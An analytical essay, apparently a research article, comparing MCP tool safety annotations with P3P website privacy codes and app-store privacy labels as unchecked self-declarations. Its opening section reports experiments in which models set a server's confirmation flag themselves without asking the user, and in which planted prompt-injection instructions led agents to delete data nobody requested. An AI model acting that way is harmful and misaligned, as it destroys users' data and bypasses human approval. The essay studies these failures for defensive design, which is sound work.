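Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the hosts to check their reading of the code. They connected each host to a test server with a tool that deletes notes, and asked the agent to delete one. The coding agent opencode and four software kits deleted the note without a confirmation prompt, even though the tool was labeled destructive. Codex CLI and Crush, another coding agent, showed a dialog before the call reached the server, and canceling the dialog stopped the call. When no user was present, Codex CLI did not make the call.

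In another version of the test, the server required a confirmation flag that the model could set itself. This stopped very little. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user.

The user had requested those deletions, but in a further experiment the researchers did as an attacker might and planted an instruction, in material the agent would read, to delete something else. They tested five low-cost models on the four kits. Four of the models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 960 runs, ranging from 10 of 240 runs for one model to 215 of 240 for another. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did.

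The outcome depended almost entirely on whether the model attempted the action. Where a destructive label was the only protection, all 180 attempts succeeded. Where the tool required a confirmation flag, 299 of 344 attempts succeeded, because the models set the flag. More expensive models might follow fewer planted instructions, but the labels in this experiment were accurate and still prevented nothing, because no host read them.

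### How ChatGPT, Codex, VS Code and Claude use the labels

OpenAI used a label of this kind before MCP existed. In late 2023 it introduced GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services through a feature named Actions. The developer could mark each operation as "consequential" or not. ChatGPT asked the user for permission each time it ran a consequential operation, and the user could not turn this off. For an inconsequential operation, it also offered an "always allow" button. If the developer left the flag out, ChatGPT treated GET requests, which by convention only fetch data, as inconsequential and all others as consequential.

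That design relied less on the developer's word than MCP annotations do. A favorable flag let the user turn off the prompt, which otherwise stayed on. When the flag was missing, ChatGPT relied on the request's HTTP method, which it could observe, although a badly built service can still delete data in response to a GET request.

ChatGPT now relies on `readOnlyHint` for servers that users connect themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, a tool without this hint counts as a write action, and write actions require confirmation by default. The user can have ChatGPT remember an approval for the rest of the conversation. Treating unlabeled tools as write actions follows MCP's cautious default.

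The rules for ordinary ChatGPT apps are less explicit. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from always asking to allowing every action. Unless another policy applies, ChatGPT approves "low-risk" actions without asking and may ask about riskier ones or deny them. Actions that may need more review include sending an email, deleting a record and making a purchase. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* says that annotations help ChatGPT and Codex choose when to ask for confirmation, but OpenAI does not explain how much they affect whether an action is judged low-risk.

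The same guide defines `destructiveHint` differently from MCP. Under OpenAI's definition, the hint should be true if a tool's effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. That seems to include sending an email, which MCP's definition does not cover. A tool has only one set of annotations for all hosts, so an author who labels an email tool correctly under one definition can mislabel it under the other.

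OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a setting that lets company administrators have new read actions in ChatGPT switched on automatically while new write actions stay off. OpenAI does not verify custom apps. If ChatGPT sorts their tools by `readOnlyHint`, as it does in developer mode, a new tool with a false read-only label would be switched on without any administrator seeing it.

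Codex has the most detailed rules, and they have become stricter. Until February 2026, its approval check let a tool marked both read-only and destructive run without approval. *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) changed the check so that a destructive label always requires approval, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now states this as a rule. The rule departs from MCP's definitions, which make `destructiveHint` meaningless on a read-only tool. It is still a sensible way to handle contradictory labels, because a tool's author has little reason to exaggerate its risk.

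The February check looked only for explicit warnings, so a tool with no annotations passed it. By the time Yao and colleagues traced the code, Codex CLI prompted for unlabeled tools too. It skipped the prompt in only two cases: if the tool was marked read-only and not marked destructive, or if it was marked both non-destructive and closed-world. Users can choose a stricter mode called "writes", added in July 2026. In this mode, as Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, explains, only a read-only label avoids the prompt, and one approval doesn't carry over to later calls. (Vaughan lists unlabeled tools as running without a prompt in the ordinary automatic mode, which conflicts with what Yao and colleagues found in the code.)

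Codex users can also hand approvals to an AI reviewer, which checks for risks such as data theft and destructive actions. It reviews only the calls that would otherwise have gone to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists tool calls that need approval "based on their tool annotations" among these. A false read-only label can therefore keep a call from reaching either the user or the reviewer.

VS Code (2025) announced support for annotations in May 2025, two months after MCP introduced them. The editor now follows a simpler rule and asks about every tool not marked read-only, except those on sandboxed servers. Setting `destructiveHint: false` has no effect in VS Code. Claude, as mentioned above, can run read-only tools without confirming each call and always prompts for destructive ones. Claude's web version also uses the hints to group tools, according to *MCP plugin*, a feature request for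 the content-management system Payload. The developer filed it because Payload generates tools for finding and deleting records but offered no way to label them.

In some hosts, a read-only label also makes tools run faster. Codex CLI runs tools with this label in parallel (Vaughan, 2026, *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does the same and starts them at about twice the usual rate (MCP Blog, 2026). This gives developers of harmless tools another reason to add the label, but it also gives developers more to gain from a false one. A false label could also do more damage, since two tools that secretly write to the same file could interfere with each other when they run at the same time.

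GitHub uses the labels on its own tools. Its MCP server has a read-only mode that offers only the tools labeled as read-only. Users select it by adding `/readonly` to the server's address. About 17% of users have turned it on, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. GitHub both writes the labels and does the filtering, so no host has to trust a stranger's label. The protection is also stronger than a prompt, because an agent cannot call a tool that the server does not offer.

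### Three ways to reduce unapproved calls

Yao and colleagues also measured how often a person has to approve a call under current defaults, using their pairs of destructive tools and hosts. Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no approval of any kind. The host prompted the user in 31.9% of pairs, and the server did so in about 3%. Most of the remaining pairs involved Qwen Code and its classifier.

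The 60.7% is close to the share of applications without an approval step (16 of 25, or 64%), so it depends heavily on which applications the researchers chose. When they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, the figure fell to 47.5%, almost exactly what it would be if those seven never let a destructive call through unapproved. But for these products the researchers had to rely on the makers' documentation, which is also self-declared. The percentages also weight every application equally, regardless of how many people use it, so they don't show what share of real deletions go unapproved.

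The researchers then recalculated the result for the 25 applications under three possible changes:

| Change | Destructive pairs with no approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (current defaults) | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions to the user | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is labeled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
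| Every destructive tool refuses to run without the user's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The last column covers tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out to be harmless.

Supporting elicitation everywhere, so that hosts relay servers' requests to the user, would help in some cases. One database server in the official registry requests the user's confirmation before dropping a database but proceeds if the host cannot relay the request. Cline and LibreChat neither relay such requests nor prompt the user themselves, so with either of them the server drops the database without confirmation. But about 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, so the change would still leave 56.7% of pairs unapproved.

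If every destructive tool refused to run without an answer, there would be no unapproved calls, but 71.0% of pairs would end in a refusal because most hosts can't relay the question. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the refusal would be pointless because the user would approve the call in the host's own dialog, but the server cannot detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host tell the server that it obtains human approval. The server would then have to trust another self-declaration, this time from the host.

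Prompting for every tool that lacks a safe label reduces the unapproved share much further, to 5.4%. But users would then have to approve calls to 82.6% of the harmless tools in the last column, up from 32.5%, and people who see that many prompts may stop reading them. A smaller share of tools in general would trigger a prompt, at most about two thirds, because at least 34.5% of the tools in the registry census had safe labels, even excluding the largest publisher.

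This change works with the labels as they are, including the missing and false ones. Better labels alone would achieve almost nothing. If every annotation became accurate but the hosts stayed the same, the 16 applications without an approval step would still delete files without asking. VS Code and Codex CLI would catch a few more destructive tools, but they already catch nearly all of them. The eight applications that prompt by rule make up 32% of the 25, and their prompts already cover 31.9% of the pairs. Perfect labels could therefore lower the unapproved share by only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 55 for the cautious default.

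The same figures suggest that a host can rely on some safe labels more than others. VS Code and Codex CLI account for 8% of the pairs, and if their rules miss 0.1 of those 8 percentage points, they let through roughly one destructive tool in a hundred. The table's rule lets through about one in 18 because it accepts `destructiveHint: false` by itself, whereas VS Code requires a read-only label and Codex CLI accepts a non-destructive tool only if it is also marked closed-world. The estimate comes from rounded percentages and a small sample of tools, but it agrees with the advice of Yao and colleagues, who note that skipping the prompt only for read-only tools would catch those wrongly marked non-destructive, though it would also mean more prompts.

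Accurate labels become valuable once hosts are cautious by default. If every harmless tool in the last column were correctly labeled safe, the same rule would prompt for none of them instead of 82.6%. Cautious defaults would also increase the incentive to add a safe label, whether true or false.

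## P3P: website privacy codes that browsers acted on

Internet Explorer 6, a web browser that Microsoft released in August 2001, blocked many cookies by default unless the website that sent them also sent a label describing how it would use them. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognize the visitor later. The browser compared the label with the user's settings and automatically accepted or blocked the cookie, but nobody checked whether the label was true.

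The labels followed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The W3C began formal work on P3P in 1997 and published the first version in 2002. Few people read privacy policies, so the designers wanted websites to publish them in a form that software could compare with each user's preferences. When Microsoft (2001) announced the new cookie settings, it hoped they would also encourage more sites to adopt P3P.

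### A privacy policy in seven tokens

In a full P3P policy, a website describes its practices by choosing from fixed lists of 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six types of recipient and five rules on how long the site keeps the data. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write the standard, explains these lists in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012). A full policy can contain several statements, so a site can declare that it shares one kind of data but not another.

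A compact policy condenses the part of the full policy that covers cookies into a string of three-letter tokens, which the site sends with the cookie. A fourth letter can show that users must opt in to a practice (i) or may opt out of it (o). The standard required every site with a compact policy to have a full one too, but Internet Explorer's cookie filter used only the compact version.

Microsoft's guide for web developers, *Privacy in Internet Explorer*, gives the example of a fictional airline. The airline collects demographic data for analysis and shares it with other companies. It also collects email addresses from customers who agree to this, and uses them only to contact those customers itself. Its compact policy is `CAO PSA CONi OTR OUR DEM ONL`:

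| Token | What the site declares |
|---|---|
| `CAO` | Users can see their contact details and some of the other data the site has on them |
| `PSA` | The site analyzes data under an ID code, without the person's identity |
| `CONi` | The site sends marketing messages to users who opt in |
| `OTR` | Data goes to companies that answer to the site but may have other privacy practices |
| `OUR` | Data goes to the site itself and companies that work for it |
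| `DEM` | The site collects demographic data, such as gender |
| `ONL` | The site collects email addresses or other online contact details |

Internet Explorer classed a cookie as "unsatisfactory" if its compact policy had a token for physical contact details, online contact details, government identifiers or financial data, together with any of nine tokens for purposes or recipients, such as telemarketing or sharing with other companies. The purpose or recipient was acceptable if its token had an added letter marking it as opt-in or opt-out.

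The filter was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a site other than the one the user is visiting, such as an advertising company with a banner on the page. By default, the browser blocked third-party cookies that were unsatisfactory or had no compact policy. It accepted unsatisfactory cookies from the visited site but deleted them when the user closed the browser.

The airline's third-party cookies fail under this rule. Their code contains `ONL` and also `OTR` without an extra letter, so the browser assumes the airline shares email addresses, which it doesn't do. The compact format had lost the information about which data went to whom. Microsoft's guide warns of this problem and suggests separate codes for separate cookies, `CAO PSA OTR DEM` and `CAO CONi ONL OUR`, both of which pass.

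The airline could also have passed by deleting `OTR` from the original code, even if it kept sharing data. The browser checked only for bad combinations of tokens, so removing a token could never make a cookie less acceptable, as long as some code remained. Internet Explorer therefore treated a third-party cookie with no code as the worst case, but treated anything missing from a code as harmless. MCP's defaults are more consistent because they treat each missing annotation as the worst case.

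Sites had a strong reason to send a code that passed. When the browser came out, web companies complained that its default setting broke some of their features, according to eWeek's *IE: Privacy Protocol Problem*. If a company's accurate code would fail, the browser would block its third-party cookie whether or not it sent that code, so the company could get the cookie accepted only by sending a false one.

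### Errors in a third of the codes

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues examined how sites were using these codes nine years later. They started from 55,636 web addresses, mostly from the records of a search engine that displayed P3P information, and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites in August 2010. A program checked each policy for nonexistent tokens, missing required tokens, and tokens that contradicted each other, and found errors in 11,176 policies.

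| Error | Codes | Share of all codes |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the errors below | 11,176 | 33.7% |
| Required tokens missing | 6,402 | 19.3% |
| Analysis of individuals declared, but no data that could identify them | 3,977 | 12.0% |
| Marketing contact declared, but no contact details | 3,899 | 11.8% |
| Nonexistent tokens | 3,839 | 11.6% |
| Decisions about individuals declared, but no data that could identify them | 1,059 | 3.2% |
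| Other contradictions | 32 to 366 each | 1.1% or less each |

Some codes had several errors. Many errors looked like slips, such as writing `OPT` for `OTP` or using `CUS`, a token that existed only in early drafts of the standard. A few sites declared both that they kept no data after a visit and that they might keep it indefinitely. The researchers did not count another 5,295 codes whose only error was an extra letter that didn't change the meaning.

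Tripod, which hosted many small websites, accounted for 23% of the faulty codes, and six domains together accounted for 40%. Counting identical codes on the same domain only once lowered the error rate from 33.7% to 23.7%.

Popular sites did no better. Of the 100 most visited, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those had errors. Amazon's entire code was `AMZN` and IMDb's was `IMDB`, neither of which is a P3P token. Hulu's code declared that it kept no data that could identify a person, but its written privacy policy said it might link people's use of the service to such data. Microsoft's msn.com, live.com and microsoft.com were also among the 21. The researchers also looked at 75 advertising networks, which depend on third-party cookies. Most sent no code with the cookie examined, and only one of the 11 codes found had an error.

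Only 21% of the sites with a compact policy also had the full policy that the standard required. The share was 26.9% for sites with error-free codes and 9.9% for sites with faulty ones, which suggests that many of the faulty codes came from people who cared little about P3P beyond getting their cookies accepted.

Internet Explorer would have accepted about 99% of all the codes at its default setting. Most of the codes in use would have passed even if every site had been truthful, because a site whose honest code would fail had no reason to send it. The high rate is therefore not in itself evidence of lying. Sites also didn't need errors to get past the filter, which would have accepted 97.6% of the faulty codes and 99.5% of the others.

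### Where the codes came from

Many sites had identical codes, so Leon and colleagues searched the web for the sources. One was a page on Microsoft's support site, which recommended the code `CAO PSA OUR`. This code appeared 2,756 times, a quarter of all the faulty codes. Internet Explorer could mistake a site's own content for third-party content when it appeared inside a frame, a separate section of a web page. If the browser then blocked the site's cookie, the site could lose track of the visitor's session. The recommended code prevented this because it mentioned no category of data, so the browser could not find a forbidden combination.

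A 2002 post on a blog of the technology publisher O'Reilly recommended a longer code that would get a cookie past any privacy setting. Leon and colleagues found this code on 4,360 sites, 13% of their sample. It contained none of the errors that their program could detect. They then looked for the written privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. They found no policy for 15 of the sites, and none of the other 15 policies properly matched the code.

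A third code appeared 2,738 times. Sites that used it declared they collected almost every category of data, including health information, political affiliations and government identifiers, but marked all the uses the browser treated as unacceptable as opt-in or opt-out. Few of these sites can have collected so much. Whoever installed the code probably cared that it worked and gave little thought to its meaning. Together, the three codes made up 30% of the sample.

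The O'Reilly code shows why the 34% error rate is a minimum for faulty codes. The program could detect a code that was malformed or contradicted itself, but it could not check whether a well-formed code described what the site did. Some of the errors it counted were harmless, though. Microsoft's airline example would have counted as faulty under the final standard because the example lacks a token for how long the airline keeps the data.

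Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from administrators who wrote codes to avoid the cookie filter without considering their accuracy. The copied codes support this conclusion, but they don't show that administrators intended to deceive users. An administrator who followed Microsoft's advice to repair a broken page may never have learned what `PSA` meant. Another may have chosen the same code to protect an advertising business. Their motives can't be determined from the code alone, and the browser accepted the cookie in both cases.

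### "This is not a P3P policy!"

Facebook's code in 2009 was the invented token `HONK`. By August 2010 it was `DSP LAW`, which means that there are ways to resolve privacy disputes and that the site's privacy policy refers to a law. Neither token concerns data. After Leon and colleagues published their study in September 2010, Facebook replaced the code with an English sentence saying that it had no P3P policy, followed by a link to a page explaining that the standard was out of date, that the W3C had suspended work on it and that most browsers did not fully support it.

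Cranor thinks an honest code would probably have caused Internet Explorer to block Facebook's third-party cookies. Facebook offered no way to opt out of tracking, and the compact format might also have exaggerated what Facebook did with the data. Amazon also changed its code, to an apparently well-formed one, but explained in its full policy file that the format could not adequately express its practices.

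The wider public heard about these codes in February 2012, after news reports that Google had bypassed cookie restrictions in Apple's Safari browser. Microsoft looked for something similar in its own browser, Internet Explorer, and reported its findings in *Google Bypassing User Privacy Settings*. Google was sending a compact policy that began "This is not a P3P policy!" and continued with a link. None of those words is a P3P token. The standard required browsers to ignore unknown tokens so that new ones could be added later. Internet Explorer did so, found nothing objectionable and accepted the cookie.

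Google's senior vice president Rachel Whetstone replied the same day. In *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, she called P3P a "self-declaration" protocol from 2002 that had largely stopped working. She argued that sites could not practically comply with it and still offer newer features such as Facebook's "Like" buttons or signing in to other sites with a Google account. She also pointed to the 11,176 faulty codes, the errors on Microsoft's own sites and the support page that had recommended one of the codes.

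Whetstone was right about Microsoft's part in the problem, and the compact format did make some honest sites look worse than they were. But "impractical" could mean that a site had no way to describe its cookie accurately, or that it could do so but the browser would then block the cookie. In the second case, the system was working as Microsoft had designed it. Google could also have sent no code and accepted the block.

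Microsoft asked Google to respect P3P settings and offered users of Internet Explorer 9 a list that blocked requests to Google's tracking servers. It also considered departing from the standard by blocking cookies with unknown tokens. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) explains that Internet Explorer 10 and 11 could do this, but only if the user ticked a box in the advanced settings.

Even with the box ticked, the check rejected only codes with undefined tokens. It would have stopped `AMZN` and Google's sentence, but `DSP LAW` and `CAO PSA OUR` contain only defined tokens and would apparently still have passed. Microsoft's own main site might have failed, because the example P3P code in Microsoft's 2012 post included `CUSo`, one of the undefined tokens that Leon and colleagues found.

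In March 2011, users filed a class action accusing Amazon of using its code to get around browser settings. The judge dismissed it that December, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged any harm, but in June 2012 allowed one claim in a revised complaint to proceed. Other users sued Facebook and Google over their codes in early 2012. The UK's privacy regulator asked Google for an explanation, according to Out-Law's *ICO 'enquires' about Google's system for serving third-party cookies*. But in late 2012, Cranor wrote on her blog that no regulator had announced an investigation of any website for a deceptive P3P policy.

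P3P was already close to its end. The W3C's working group closed in 2006 because too few companies took part, and by 2013 Internet Explorer was the only mainstream browser that still supported the standard. Around 2016, ITPro Today's *Should I turn on Internet Explorer's 'Enable Strict P3P Validation' option?* reported that Microsoft was letting its support fade too. The strict setting was missing from the copy it described of Internet Explorer 11 on Windows 10.

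### Enforcement, adoption or design?

Cranor blames the lack of enforcement. Companies had little reason to adopt P3P until Internet Explorer began to block cookies, which gave them a reason to send whatever code would pass. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Comments on Federal Trade Commission Preliminary Staff Report* (2011), she warned the US consumer protection agency that any successor would face the same problem. If browsers and other software gave sites an advantage for using a privacy label, more sites would adopt it, but more would also misrepresent their practices.

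Websites could in principle be penalized for false P3P policies. At a W3C workshop in 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding, and Leon and colleagues thought that the Federal Trade Commission had the authority to act on false ones. But the chance of being penalized was close to zero, so even a heavy penalty would not have deterred websites. Publicity alone led Facebook and Amazon to change their codes, but browsers still accepted Facebook's cookies under its new code.

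Rigo Wenning, the W3C's legal counsel, instead blamed browser makers for P3P's failure. He told Out-Law (2009) that they did not support it or show users the information that sites provided. Adoption by websites was also modest. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) found P3P policies on 10% of the sites in the top 20 results of typical searches, and on 21% for shopping searches.

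Low adoption explains why P3P was of little use to most people, but it does not explain well why sites that did adopt it used false codes. If more browsers had blocked cookies in the same way, sites would have had even more to gain from a false code. But low adoption may have made false codes easier to excuse, since Facebook and Google could point out that hardly anyone else used the standard. The president of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites and did not check their P3P codes, likewise said that P3P's irrelevance had encouraged sites not to comply.

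The case for blaming poor design is stronger. Cranor herself describes how people who wrote P3P policies confused some of its terms. Many commercial sites, for instance, declared a "historical" purpose that the designers had meant for government archives. Internet Explorer ignored full policies when it filtered cookies, so a false one brought no direct reward, yet they were still often wrong. Of 14,720 full policies, 73% had syntax errors, and at all 21 popular sites that Cranor and colleagues compared, the full policy conflicted with the site's written privacy policy. Many of these errors evidently came from confusion.

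But confusion can't account for `HONK`, which nobody would write to describe a privacy policy. If Internet Explorer had rejected codes with missing, unknown or contradictory tokens, it would have stopped that code and caught all 11,176 errors in the study. But sites could then have switched to a well-formed code such as the one from the O'Reilly blog. Leon and colleagues expected that stricter checks might lead to more errors that software can't easily detect.

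Cranor's argument therefore holds for deliberate misstatement, which only checks on sites' actual practices, backed by penalties, could have discouraged. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole error rate. Whether enforcement would have been enough is also unknown, since no regulator tried it. Fining thousands of small sites for misusing a vocabulary they didn't understand might have led them to drop P3P.

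### How tool annotations compare

As with P3P, the basic weakness of tool annotations is that software acts on unchecked labels. In both systems, people can also end up with labels they haven't thought about. Website administrators copied `CAO PSA OUR` from a support page, and ToolUniverse labels developers' tools read-only unless they change the default.

The most worrying parallel is with the cautious rule from the previous section, under which every host would prompt the user unless a tool is labeled safe. Internet Explorer introduced a similar rule for third-party cookies, which persuaded advertising networks and many other companies to use P3P. But the rule also made a passing code valuable whether or not it was true, and cautious hosts would make "safe" labels valuable in the same way.

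Tool authors would probably still face less pressure to mislabel than website operators did. A blocked cookie could stop an advertising company from tracking people or break a login, and most users had no idea why. A tool accurately labeled destructive still works once the user approves the call.

False tool annotations are harder to spot than false P3P codes by reading the labels alone. Invented words in a site's P3P code showed that its operator was indifferent to P3P, but an annotation can only be set to true or false, and a false `readOnlyHint: true` looks exactly like an accurate one. A program like the one Leon and colleagues used would find little except tools marked both read-only and destructive.

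However, the behavior behind a label is easier to check for tools than for websites. A browser could not see what a company did with data on its servers. An auditor can give a tool test files and see whether it deletes them, although a tool that runs on a remote server may also change things the auditor can't see. Users are also more likely to notice missing files than a cookie that tracks them across websites, so their complaints will expose some false labels.

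A website could publish a P3P code without anyone's permission, and no one could remove the site if the code was false. Tool authors can also publish on their own, but those who want to be listed in Anthropic's or OpenAI's directory have to pass a review and can lose their listing. Apple and Google had similar power over app developers when they introduced privacy labels in their app stores.

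## Privacy labels in the Apple and Google app stores

Since December 2020, Apple has required a privacy label for every new or updated app in its App Store. Google has required a similar label, the Data Safety section, in its Play store since July 2022. Both list the data an app collects and why, so that people can check this before installing the app.

Developers fill in the privacy labels for their own apps, as website operators did with P3P codes. But an app store has a copy of each app and can run it to check the label, which ought to make these labels more reliable than P3P codes.

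Developers have a reason to understate what they collect. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which demand for an app fell when its label disclosed that it collected sensitive data.

### What developers must declare

Suppose a developer publishes a free flashlight app whose own code sends no data. To earn money, the developer adds an advertising company's library (a package of ready-made code). The library sends the phone's advertising identifier and rough location to that company, which combines them with data from other apps. Both stores make the developer responsible for declaring this, even though the developer never sees the data and may not know that the library sends it.

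On Apple's form, the developer selects from 32 kinds of data and places each selected kind under one or more of three headings. "Data Used to Track You" covers data that is combined with other companies' data for advertising or passed to a data broker. For data under the other two headings, "Data Linked to You" and "Data Not Linked to You", the developer also picks from six purposes, such as analytics. A developer with nothing to declare selects "Data Not Collected" instead of the three headings. Google's form separates data that the developer collects from data that goes to other companies, and includes questions about security, such as whether the app encrypts data on its way to a server.

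The two stores also define their terms differently:

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| When data counts as collected | It leaves the phone, and the developer or a partner keeps it longer than it takes to answer the request | It leaves the phone |
| What developers may leave out | Data that users knowingly enter, if the app collects it only rarely, outside its main function and not for tracking | Data that a server processes only in passing, and end-to-end encrypted messages |
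| Sharing with other companies | No separate list | A separate list, which may omit transfers to service providers, transfers for legal reasons, anonymized data, and transfers the user started or agreed to |

An app can send a lot of data off a phone without making its privacy label false. Under Apple's definition, a weather app does not collect any data if it sends the user's location to fetch a forecast and then discards the location.

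Privacy labels are compulsory in both stores, but many apps lack them. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, examined 1.1 million Android apps with at least 1,000 downloads. In May 2023, ten months after Google's deadline, only 46.8% had a label. The share rose steadily with popularity, from 39% of the least downloaded apps to all of those with over ten billion downloads. Coverage was higher in Apple's store, where Ali and colleagues found labels on 995,000 of 1.2 million apps in January 2024. Developers must now provide a label when they submit an update to either store, so an app that is never updated can remain without one.

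Making labels compulsory seems to have improved coverage more than accuracy. Very few iPhone developers added a label before they had to. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) followed Apple's labels for 66 weeks and found that their number rose steadily, but also found signs that developers who had to add a label to publish an update were declaring too little.

Software can now also read Google's labels. Google's *App metadata bundles for data safety* describes how the declarations reach Android phones as structured files along with the app. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google planned to show some of this information when an app requests permission to use the phone's data. A false label could then influence whether a user grants access.

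### Checking labels against what apps send

The most direct way to test a privacy label is to run the app and see what data leaves the phone. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) did this with 1,687 popular apps from the German App Store in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*. They put invented values on an iPhone, such as a made-up device name, and searched each app's network traffic for them. Each app ran for one minute without anyone touching the screen.

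One study found 276 apps that sent data missing from their labels. Later papers usually quote this as 16% of the apps studied, but 641 of those apps had no label. Among the apps with a label, the rate was about 27%.

Many of these omissions were mild. More than half of the 276 apps sent the version of the phone's operating system undeclared, which the researchers consider arguably not personal data. About 35 sent the phone's location. Another test looked for Apple's advertising identifier, and 70 apps tried to send it without declaring that they collected identifiers for tracking. (The phone supplied only zeros, because the user had not agreed to tracking.)

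A one-minute test without any taps shows only part of what an app does, so the true number of undeclared transmissions must be higher. But Apple counts data as collected only if someone keeps it, and the researchers could not see what happened to the data on the receiving server, so some of the 276 labels may be technically correct.

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested 5,102 iPhone apps with a program that tapped through each one for three minutes. The program recorded what data the app read and sent, and estimated the purpose from clues such as the receiving company. Of these apps, 3,423 (67%) had a faulty label. That count includes labels that named the right data but the wrong purpose, but 3,281 apps (64%) sent at least one kind of data that their label omitted.

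This is not an estimate for the whole App Store, because the researchers sampled apps whose code could read sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies, and such apps are more likely to have faulty labels. The program, however, undercounted faulty labels. Four students who explored 81 apps by hand found faulty labels on 64, while the program flagged only 49, partly because it could not get past many login screens.

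Arkalakis and colleagues started with 4,986 Android apps, taking up to 250 of the top free apps in each of 20 categories. They repeated the main test in March, June and September 2023, running each app for five minutes. Each time, about 81% of the apps had at least one discrepancy with their labels.

The 81% combines two tests, and one of them is much stricter than Google's rules. To check the list of collected data, the researchers recorded when an app called a function that returns personal or device information. About 69% of apps failed this test. But Google counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone, so an app that checks how much memory is free without sending that information anywhere could fail even if its label is correct.

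The second test looked for data in network traffic, as the iPhone studies did, and 42% to 44% of apps sent data that their developers had not declared as shared. This is the better figure to compare with the others, but it includes transfers that Google lets developers leave out, such as those to service providers, because the researchers regard these exemptions as loopholes. The test also missed any data that an app encrypted or heavily disguised before sending.

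### Checking labels against privacy policies

Running apps takes time, so other researchers compared labels with developers' privacy policies, which both stores require and software can read in bulk. Ali and colleagues trained language models to recognize statements about data collection, applied them to the policies of 474,669 iPhone apps, and translated the results into Apple's categories.

The policies described far more data collection than the labels did. Of the apps labeled "Data Not Collected", 97% had a policy that indicated otherwise. Only 4% of paid apps had labels declaring data linked to the user, but the policies of 76% suggested they collected it. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) summarizes a separate comparison by Jain and colleagues, which found possible discrepancies in 88% of the iPhone apps that had both a label and a policy.

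These rates are high partly because privacy policies don't reliably describe what apps do. A company that wants legal protection has reason to reserve the right to collect more data than it does, and one policy often covers a website and several products. Ali and colleagues removed passages that explicitly concerned websites, but general statements would remain. They also found that 65% of the apps they checked may have used a template for the policy. A developer who copies a standard policy for a simple calculator app may have a correct label and a policy that overstates what the app collects.

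In the Mozilla Foundation report *See No Evil*, Stopper and Caltrider (2023) compared Google's labels for the 20 most installed free apps and the 20 most installed paid apps with the apps' privacy policies. They rated 16 as poor, 15 as needing improvement and six as OK, and left three ungraded. Google made the same objection in a statement to Android Police (2023), saying that the report confused company-wide policies with labels for individual apps.

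Google's objection is fair in some cases. Mozilla gave Minecraft a poor rating, although the game's policy was Microsoft's general privacy statement, which has no information specific to the game. The objection is weaker for Snapchat, which declared on its label that it shared no data with other companies, while its policy described sharing data with outside games inside the app. Mozilla argued that Google's exemption for service providers did not apply there, because the policy did not describe those companies as providing a service to Snapchat.

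Comparing an app's label with its privacy policy can also miss errors, because a developer who doesn't know what the app sends will leave it out of both. Xiao and colleagues found 2,346 apps whose labels and policies agreed with each other but omitted data that the apps sent.

*Data Safety vs. App Privacy* describes earlier work in which Khandelwal and colleagues compared the labels of about 165,000 apps available in both the Apple and Google stores. Most of the apps with labels in both stores had inconsistencies between the two. Comparing labels is an easy way to find ones worth checking, but it can't show which label is wrong. Both may be right, because the stores define collection differently and an app's iPhone and Android versions can contain different code.

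### How one label can be 5% or 97% wrong

"Data Not Collected" is the most favorable label in Apple's store, and several studies have tested it. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022), one of these studies, searched the code of 1,759 iPhone apps for libraries that track users.

| Evidence against "Data Not Collected" | Share of apps with that label |
|---|---|
| The app sent the phone's location within a minute (Koch and colleagues) | 5% (8 of 168) |
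| The app sent the operating system's version within a minute (Koch and colleagues) | 55% (92 of 168) |
| The app contained at least one tracking library (Kollnig and colleagues) | 80% |
| The app's policy described data collection (Ali and colleagues) | 97% |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of evidence, although the samples also differ. The first row covers sensitive data that researchers saw leave the phone. The third covers code that could send data but may be inactive, and the last covers what a developer's lawyers allow for. Someone could therefore accurately cite either 5% or 97%, depending on whether they wanted to defend or criticize the labels.

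The traffic studies come closest to testing what a user wants to know. Between about a quarter and two thirds of the labels they tested omitted some data that the app sent. The share that omitted data as sensitive as location was probably much smaller on popular iPhone apps, although one minute of traffic without any taps is too little evidence to confirm this. The share of inaccurate labels therefore depends on which omissions count, and estimates for tool annotations also depend on definitions, such as whether sending an email counts as destructive.

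### Why developers get their labels wrong

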